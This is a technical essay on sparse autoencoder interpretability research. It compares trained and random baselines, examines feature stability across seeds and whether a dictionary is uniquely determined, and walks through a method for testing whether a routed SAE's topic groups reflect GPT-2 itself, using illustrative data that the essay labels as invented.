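A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on 16 different words has 4 bits. In trained models the average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In randomised models it was usually lower and didn't rise.

The control had high entropy at every layer, but its latents fired on many tokens with nothing in common, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. Entropy combined with interpretability is more informative. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. In the randomised versions, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description tended to be.

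This is decent evidence that SAEs find something in trained models that they don't find in random ones, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But entropy would miss some learned features. A latent that fired on "bank" only in texts about money would have an entropy of 0, even though the model has to use context to tell which meaning is intended.

### A trained model with a partly random dictionary

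Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start has to stay at 0.8 or more.
- In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine where each latent fires stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and decoder directions.

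The paper's baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance.

Sparse probing here means predicting a label, such as a person's profession, from the single best latent. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, researchers copy selected latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success on the targeted fact and on the facts that should stay the same.

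No single baseline reached all four of these numbers. The soft-frozen decoder accounts for the strong results on interpretability, editing and explained variance, but its probing score was only 0.66. The 0.69 came from a fully frozen decoder, whose random directions the researchers had drawn to match the covariance of Gemma's activations. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

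| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The stricter versions score much lower on explained variance and editing. The editing gap is larger than it looks, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the country but leave everything else intact. The frozen decoders lose about three quarters of the fully trained SAE's advantage over that baseline. Interpretability also drops when the encoder is random. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives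 0.5.

At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, all versions had similar editing scores. But even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so editing barely worked with any dictionary. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences statistically, with three training runs per version. Across the two models, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Three runs may have been too few to detect a difference in the rest.

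### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline. Korznikov and colleagues tried it because, early in the training of one SAE, explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starts. They suspected that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to these random directions. They also calculated that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of the Gemma SAE's 73,728 latents.

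That calculation is about a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a latent's starting direction. The constraint still leaves a lot of room for learning. If $r$ is the random start, a latent at the limit has the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any direction at right angles to $r$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost at right angles to $r$. So training can give a latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature lowers the error most, while two random directions typically have about 0.02.

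Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with any feature. Explained variance was then 0.69 and the editing score 0.68, compared with 0.43 and 0.56 for fixed, uniformly random directions. Even a small learned component seems to account for much of these scores. The soft-frozen results are good evidence that latents can score well without pointing closely at features, but weaker evidence that random latents can.

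The frozen-decoder autoencoder is also partly trained, because its encoder, with about 170 million weights, still learns when to use each direction. This may explain why it does better on probing, which uses only the latents' activations, than on editing, which also uses their directions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from the decoder's large set of random directions.

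### Why the best of 73,728 latents can predict a label

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that among thousands of candidate latents, many will correlate with any target by chance. Testing on new texts removes correlations that exist only in the first sample. But if one of many latents with random directions happens to lie fairly close to the direction that separates the two classes, it will also predict the label on new texts.

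A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same size in 100 equally important dimensions, and the best linear probe is right 95% of the time. A direction whose cosine similarity to the best one is $c$ then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi(1.645\,c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical random direction, with $c = 0.1$, is right 57% of the time. The best of 73,728 random directions would have $c \approx 0.4$ and be right about 75% of the time, although nobody trained any of them. With 2,304 equally important dimensions, the best one would reach only 56%, so the inflation depends on how many dimensions carry most of the variation.

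The frozen encoder tests this most directly because random weights decide where its latents fire. It scored 0.64, but that may not require a large dictionary, since Karvonen and colleagues report 0.65 at the same layer for probing entries of the activation itself. Korznikov and colleagues are right that 0.69 or 0.72 isn't impressive by itself, but it is unclear how much of either score comes from the dictionary's size.

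Single-latent probing is also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests on one unchanged Gemma dictionary with different random seeds. Two single-latent scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. With five latents, the threshold falls to 0.012, and full training beats the best baseline by 0.05. Differences between training runs add noise, but probing with five latents separates the trained SAE from all the baselines more clearly than probing with one.

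### Where trained models score higher

Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison like Heap and colleagues' but with more kinds of score. They trained TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, before and after the model's own training. Interpretability was only slightly higher for the trained model. This largely agrees with Heap and colleagues' result, although Karvonen and colleagues measured interpretability with detection rather than fuzzing.

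Most supervised scores, which use labelled concepts, were clearly better for the trained model, including sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. To measure spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as only male professors and female nurses. They delete the latents most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing the profession. One supervised score, targeted probe perturbation, was better for the random model. It measures whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's probe.

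Chanin's audit weakens both of these last results. With 500 deleted latents, both scores got worse over the course of training SAEs on Gemma. On synthetic data with planted features, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Targeted probe perturbation scores, at the usual setting of ten deleted latents, barely correlated with how well a dictionary matched the planted features. Chanin recommends against using either score.

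Sparse probing was more reliable. In the same synthetic test, its scores mostly had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.9 with how well the dictionaries matched the planted features they had room for. Trained Pythia's advantage in probing is therefore the most reliable part of Karvonen and colleagues' comparison.

Some of that advantage exists before anyone trains an SAE. Probes on the full activations were 94% accurate for trained Pythia and 84% for the random version. The labels are easier to read from the trained model's activations, which are also what its SAE is trained on. Probes can reach 84% on the random model from words alone because topics and languages differ in vocabulary. To measure what the SAE adds, researchers have to compare it with simpler methods on the same model. On random Pythia, the SAEs did about as well as reading the residual stream directly, or worse.

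This comparison supports the claim that SAE latents from a trained model carry more information about labelled concepts than latents from a random one. It doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues, whose evidence is about average interpretability and reconstruction. It also doesn't rebut the findings of Korznikov and colleagues, because they used a trained language model in every test, and a partly random dictionary can pass on what that model has learned.

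### Tests that random dictionaries fail

Some less common tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that changing the latents of a fully random TopK dictionary with 131,072 latents had no interpretable effect on the language model's output, even in late layers, where such effects are usually easiest to describe.

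*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match symbols from sources such as formal mathematics. A random encoder with the same width and nearly the same average number of active latents performed worse than the trained SAE. The comparison is imperfect because the random encoder's activations were much less even. It averaged 123 active latents per token, with a median of only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired in the sample used to set its threshold.

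In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to test whether dictionaries trained from different seeds have latents that do the same thing. Li paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose direction matched it best, removed each in turn, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of the trained pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, but none passed when the second dictionary had a frozen random decoder.

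The 0% is less surprising than it looks. At the layer where Li removed the latents, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

relative to the first latent's contribution. Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible $r$, this falls to a quarter only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, and a random direction will almost never be that close to a learned one. The random decoder therefore fails almost by construction.

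The passes are more informative, since independent training runs often disagree. However, Li's controls randomised the SAE, its training data or the matching, but not the vision model. A simple latent, like the one for "Stark" in random Pythia, might also reappear across seeds in a network that had learned nothing.

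## How can a researcher test whether one regularity belongs to the model?

Suppose a researcher trains a Switch SAE with eight experts on GPT-2 and reads the texts that the router sends to each one. One expert gets mostly sport, another mostly law, and the researcher reports that "this model sorts its concepts into eight topics". Quality scores can't test this, because they rate the dictionary as a whole. Testing the claim itself takes eight steps:

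| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim precisely | Which results would contradict it | Whether it is true |
| 2. Name the settings that could produce the pattern | Where to look for an effect of the tool | Effects of assumptions nobody noticed |
| 3. Write down what each explanation predicts | Which results separate the explanations | Explanations nobody listed |
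| 4. Vary the settings and the seed | Whether the pattern depends on them | Biases that every version shares |
| 5. Run a random baseline | Whether the pattern needs a trained model | Whether the text or the architecture produced what survives |
| 6. Plant a known structure | Whether the tool finds it, and finds nothing where there is nothing | Whether the model resembles the planted data |
| 7. Use a tool with different assumptions | Whether the pattern depends on the first tool's assumptions | Biases that both tools share |
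| 8. Intervene on the model | Whether the output responds to the pattern | Whether the model normally uses it |

### From a claim to numbers

The sentence about eight topics contains three claims: that GPT-2's activations fall into separate groups, that there are eight groups, and that GPT-2 uses them. The number is the easiest to doubt, since the researcher chose it. The researcher also chose a load-balancing loss, which pushes the groups towards equal sizes, and a rule of one expert per token, which puts a text about sports law in a single group.

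The eight groups have at least three possible explanations. GPT-2's activations may fall into eight groups. The activations may instead vary smoothly, with the router dividing them into eight. Or the groups may come from the text and appear in any network that passes the text along.

To compare them, the researcher needs a score for how well two routers agree. For every pair of tokens, each router either puts both in the same expert or separates them. Let $A$ be the share of pairs that the two routers treat alike. This share is high even for routers that assign tokens to $N$ equal experts at random, because most pairs are then apart in both:

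$$E = \frac{1}{N^2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

$E$ is 63% for four experts, 78% for eight and 88% for 16, so the raw share would rise with the number of experts even if the groups meant nothing. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

It is 0 on average for random groups and 1 for identical ones.

Two idealised cases give exact predictions. If GPT-2 had eight equal and well-separated groups, every router with eight experts should find them and agreement would be 1. Routers with four experts would have to merge the groups in pairs, and if each seed chose the pairs at random, agreement would average 0.43. With 16 experts, each group would split in two, and random splits would give 0.47. In the second case, the activations lie evenly around a circle, and each router cuts it into equal arcs from a random starting point. Average agreement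 is then

$$\frac{2/3 - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

The table compares these predictions with invented results, which only illustrate how to read such a test. Each invented score is an average over the ten possible pairs of five seeds.

| | 4 experts | 8 experts | 16 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for eight equal groups | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Predicted for a circle without groups | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
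| Invented result, trained GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Invented result, randomised GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The score of 0.61 with eight experts is not good evidence for the eight topics, because a circle with no groups gives about the same score. Eight real groups should also produce a peak at eight, and there isn't one, which a researcher who tested only eight experts would have missed. Most of the agreement remains in the randomised model, so the text probably accounts for much of it. The remaining difference of about 0.09 may reflect something that GPT-2 learned.

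The lack of a peak in agreement at eight experts is evidence against eight equal groups, but not yet against eight unequal ones. If one group held most of the activations, the load-balancing loss would split it among several experts. The split might differ between seeds, which would lower agreement at eight experts. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with weaker balancing and count how many tokens each expert receives.

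### How many latents come back with a new seed?

Most published work on seeds compares single latents instead of groups. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share was 30% for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. When they compared nine seeds, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one dictionary.

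A latent may match something in the model even if a dictionary trained from another seed has no close match for it. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting where it fired. A single run therefore misses some meaningful latents, so a latent's absence from a second run is weak evidence that it matches nothing in the model.

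Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They measure consistency as the average similarity of the paired decoder directions. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are directions from two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, and $M$ is a one-to-one pairing, then

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(a_i, b_j)|$$

TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because poor matches also add to an average. If 42% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.3, the average would be 0.57.

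The measure explains only part of the difference. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionaries had half as many latents as those of Paulo and Belrose and described the residual stream instead of the output of one MLP. They also tried several training settings and kept those with the highest consistency across three runs, so 0.80 is probably close to the best available score rather than a typical one. The results also conflict on which rule is more stable. Song and colleagues got the highest scores with TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

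Reporting several measures would make such results easier to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the average similarity to the nearest latent in the other dictionary, the share of latents whose nearest match is above 0.7, and the stricter share that Paulo and Belrose used. The first two can match several latents to the same partner.

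An average similarity should also be compared with the level expected by chance. With about 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, as many as in Song and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the nearest neighbour has a similarity of only about 0.15, so an average of 0.80 is far above chance. In their small synthetic test, which had 16 planted features in eight dimensions, random directions would score roughly 0.6. TopK matched the planted features with a score of 0.97, but the classic SAE's 0.63 was hardly better than chance.

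The share of stable latents also depends on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256, after a billion training tokens. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap with a larger k, and more with longer training. A statement such as "64% of this model's features are stable" therefore describes a model and a dictionary together. (Researchers who can afford only one run can still estimate which latents would recur. Six statistics from a single dictionary separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.869.)

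*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unstable latents concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur across seeds. Suppose a model stores some information in a plane, and one dictionary's two latents lie along the plane's horizontal and vertical axes. If another seed's latents lie along the diagonals, every match has a similarity of only 0.71, although both dictionaries describe the same plane. The plane would then belong to the model, while the choice of axes would depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that individual unstable latents had little effect on the model's function, which fits this account.

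### When is there only one right dictionary?

Training longer or on more data can make dictionaries trained from different random seeds match only if the activations favour one dictionary over the others. A dictionary is identifiable if the activations and the stated assumptions determine it completely, apart from the order and scale of its latents.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which this fails. An activation has only two possible values, $u$ and $v$, and each occurs half of the time. In one explanation, two concepts are equally common and each always produces its own value. In another, concept $a$ is present three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while concept $b$ always produces $v$. This also gives $u$ and $v$ half of the time each, so collecting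 more activations could not show which explanation is right. Yet when $v$ occurs, only one concept is possible under the first explanation, while $a$ and $b$ are equally likely under the second.

For sparse dictionaries, Song and colleagues use the spark condition, which requires that no two different combinations of at most k latents add up to the same activation. Latents with directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) violate it for k = 2, because the second direction equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the third. The condition can hold only if k is at most half the number of dimensions.

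If the spark condition holds, the reconstruction is perfect and the data include enough combinations of latents, a theorem guarantees that any two such dictionaries are the same up to order and scale. The theorem's formula for how many activations are enough is $k\binom{n}{k}^2$, which gives 940,800 for Song and colleagues' 16 planted features with k = 3. They did well with 50,000, so fewer can be enough. For 16,384 latents and k = 32, the formula gives about $10^{200}$. Real dictionaries also have reconstruction errors, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

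Even when the answer is unique, training may not find it. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with equally common features, the random directions almost certainly met the spark condition, but BatchTopK still recovered almost none of the features.

Song and colleagues also tested dictionaries with more or fewer latents than planted features. With twice as many latents as features, dictionaries matched the planted features well (0.95) but each other less well (0.77), because different seeds led to different uses of the spare latents. With a tenth as many, they scored 0.75 against the planted features and 0.60 against each other. On Pythia-160M, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

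### Are there atomic features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries differ less than these results suggest. They assume that a model builds every activation from at most $K$ directions in a fixed list, and they call these directions atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ latents at a time. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are atoms would sometimes need at least $2K$ at a time.

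They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone whose window looks out on a tree by a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, that person would need both "sidewalktree" and a word like "nosidewalk", when "tree" would do.

The theorem assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes discussed by Leask and colleagues violate this condition if colour and shape are always equally strong, which is why combined latents such as "blue square" could replace the separate ones. Language surely violates it too, since many combinations of concepts never occur.

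A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too narrow and only approximately accurate. With a suitable k, they should recover the most common atoms, provided that any atom sometimes occurs without any other. But if the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the guarantee covers only on the order of 16 atoms for a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

The experiments went much better than that. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary with 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in each of five wider dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

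The theory also predicts that a general latent that disappears as a dictionary widens will eventually return. The latent for words starting with "a" did this, becoming less accurate at middle widths as more specific latents took over, then recovering at the largest. When the researchers gave the narrower dictionaries the same k as the widest ones, the drop in accuracy disappeared, so too low a k may have caused the splitting.

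This is good evidence that many latents don't depend on one choice of width. It is weaker evidence that they are indivisible units, because a mixture of two concepts that usually occur together could also persist across widths. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, since a small change in the data can rotate directions with similar variance. A randomised embedding model would be a harder baseline, because it would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

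### Choosing a random baseline

The right randomisation depends on the claim. To test whether GPT-2 learned the eight topics, the researcher should randomise its weights. A random rotation of the activations is more suitable for testing whether single coordinates have special meanings, because it replaces the axes but preserves all the distances between activations. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses this control for a model designed to have meaningful coordinates.

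The researcher should also give the random model its own dictionary, trained on that model's activations with a full training run. The trained model's router would probably fail on the randomised activations because it was never trained on such inputs.

### Planting groups and taking them away

Next, the researcher could run the same Switch SAE on three sets of synthetic activations with the same overall variance as GPT-2's: one with eight equal groups, one with eight very unequal groups, and one that varies smoothly. If agreement peaked at eight for both grouped sets and stayed flat for the smooth one, the flat result on GPT-2 would be evidence against eight such groups there. If the unequal groups produced no peak, the test couldn't rule out unequal groups in GPT-2.

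Chanin calibrated benchmarks for SAEs in a similar way. Besides 35 trained dictionaries, the tests included a perfect one built from the planted features, two with random weights, and one whose decoder directions had been shuffled among the latents. A good benchmark should rank the perfect dictionary first and the broken ones last. Some benchmarks failed to do this, and comparing only trained dictionaries could not have revealed the failure.

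The planted features came from *SynthSAEBench*, which is much larger than most synthetic tests. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and two thirds belong to trees in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. The standard test uses dictionaries with 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than the model has features.

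No dictionary detected the planted features very well. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 but reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations did contain the information. Matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but matched the features badly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance while matching fewer features, because its flexible encoder could use accidental overlaps between directions.

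Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. Every planted feature is a straight direction, which matches the assumption built into SAEs, so a failure probably reflects a flaw in the tool. A tool that passes might still fail on a language model whose concepts lie on curves. The developers also warn of "unknown unknowns", and they have no way to know how many features or how much hierarchy a realistic test should have.

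Hierarchy could also affect the eight-topic result. Mankash and colleagues trained small models on data with 32 hidden causes in eight broader domains. In their routed models, the choice of experts carried about 3.0 nats of information about the cause (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the causes are equally common, knowing the domain would give only $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ nats and knowing the exact cause $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$, so the routers distinguished much more than domains. But these models had 32 experts, as many as there were causes. With eight experts, a router might have sorted the data into the eight domains, and both groupings would be correct. The researcher studying GPT-2 should therefore also try 32 and 64 experts, since a model with topics and subtopics could produce more than one peak.

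### Why agreement between tools can prove little

Suppose a tool reports a pattern 90% of the time when it is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. One report multiplies the odds that the pattern is real by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A report from a second tool with the same error rates and independent mistakes would multiply them by 1.5 again. But reports from any number of tools that make exactly the same mistakes as the first would add no evidence.

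Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Latents at neighbouring layers of Gemma can therefore match partly because they began as the same direction. Someone who treated those dictionaries as independent would overestimate how far features persist across layers. Dictionaries trained from different seeds can also share a bias.

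Even with properly different seeds, an artefact can appear in every run if it lowers the training loss. In the feature hedging example with one latent for "starts with S" and "short", the lowest error was about 13 degrees away from the correct direction, and every seed should end up there. Two such dictionaries would have a similarity of 1 to each other but only 0.97 to the true feature. Song and colleagues found that runs usually agreed less with each other than with the truth, and they treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. That bound is unreliable when all the runs make the same mistake. Equal expert sizes are another stable artefact, since the load-balancing loss rewards them in every run.

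A second Switch SAE with eight experts would therefore be a poor check on the eight topics. A better check would use no router, no balancing loss and no preset number of groups. The researcher could fit a mixture model without a penalty for uneven use and count the components it needs. This method gave nearly the right number in Candocia and colleagues' synthetic tests. But a mixture model still assumes that clusters exist, so it might also divide a smooth range into clusters. The researcher could test that assumption more directly by moving along the activations from one supposed topic to the next and checking whether there are few activations in between.

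### Changing the model's activations

All the steps so far describe activations. To find out whether GPT-2 uses the groups, the researcher has to change an activation and look at the output.

Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows why a good geometric match isn't enough. Bal trained a toy model that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. A TopK dictionary with k = 4 matched all 22 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Bal then checked whether each matching latent fired when only its feature was present, whether removing the latent lowered that feature's output more than the others, and whether switching it on raised that output.

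Two of the 22 latents never fired for their features, although their similarities were above 0.999. The toy model had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions along one line, and the dictionary had a single latent for both. This latent fired on feature 1 but couldn't fire on feature 8, because a latent's activation can't be negative. It could still be used to produce feature 8. When Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average.

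The match passed only because the measure ignores the sign of the similarity. PW-MCC also ignores the sign, so two dictionaries could score well on it with latents that fire on opposite things. Checking signs would have caught both cases without any intervention.

In a worse dictionary, with k = 13, three of 18 matched latents never fired. The abstract's figure of "up to 77%" comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 best matches, only one of which Bal names as passing the 0.9 cut-off. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small. Seven had a match above a lower cut-off of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matched latents that never fire could be anything from under 1% to over 50%. For anyone who studies topics, it is more worrying that one latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography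 and law.

To test whether the eight topics belong to GPT-2, the researcher could move an activation a short distance within one expert's region, then the same distance across the border into another's, and compare how much GPT-2's predictions change. Crossing the border should have a larger effect if GPT-2 itself separates the topics, and about the same effect if the router divided a smooth range. Both steps have to stay close to naturally occurring activations, since a large change can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to topic.

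If the two effects turn out equal, that result and the invented scores would leave a more modest claim. GPT-2's activations would differ gradually between kinds of text, partly because of what GPT-2 has learned, and the researcher's choice of eight experts would have divided them into eight groups. A larger effect at the border would instead support the groups, but not the number eight, because one border could be real even if the others were arbitrary.

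### Building the structure into the model

Researchers can avoid some of these questions by training a model that is sparse or routed from the start. In *Sparse Transformer*, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule lets only eight be active per token. This sparsity is therefore part of the model, and researchers can see which neurons are active without training a dictionary.

The neurons are also easier to describe. On a test where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Neurons in a dense model with equally wide MLPs scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity. In 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its predicted token, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

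The sparse model's main drawback is that its MLPs were eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss, and 3.5% of its neurons were dead. It has only five layers and learned from simple children's stories, so it is unclear how much extra width harder text would require. The model is also useful for testing interpretability tools on real language, because its neurons provide a known answer to check against. SAEs recovered the neurons' output directions less well than transcoders did, even though the SAEs had exactly the right width and k.

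Mixture of Wide Experts builds the routing into the model instead. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, every chosen expert can write to all entries of the residual stream. Mankash and colleagues gave each expert its own entry, so experts can't overwrite one another within a layer. Each layer has 768 experts, and the router picks 38 per token.

| | Dense | Wide experts | Ordinary mixture of experts |
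|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 103.5 million | 274.2 million | 363.7 million |
| Operations per token | 133.2 million | 133.4 million | 137.8 million |
| Loss (lower is better) | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
| Specificity of descriptions | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |

Specificity measures how much better a description fits its own coordinate than another coordinate's description does, on a scale where 0 means no better. The wide experts score highest, but they use 2.6 times as many parameters as the dense model to reach a slightly lower loss. Their perplexity is also about 22% higher than that of the ordinary mixture of experts, which uses about 3% more operations. An SAE trained on the dense model's outputs reached a specificity of 0.489, so a developer could get most of the benefit without changing the model.

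Building structure into a model also doesn't remove the designer's influence. Mankash and colleagues still needed a small load-balancing loss to keep the router stable, so the balanced use of experts again partly reflects training pressure. If developers trained a language model with eight experts, it really would sort tokens into eight groups. But the developers would have chosen that number, and it wouldn't be evidence of how GPT-2 organises what it has learned.
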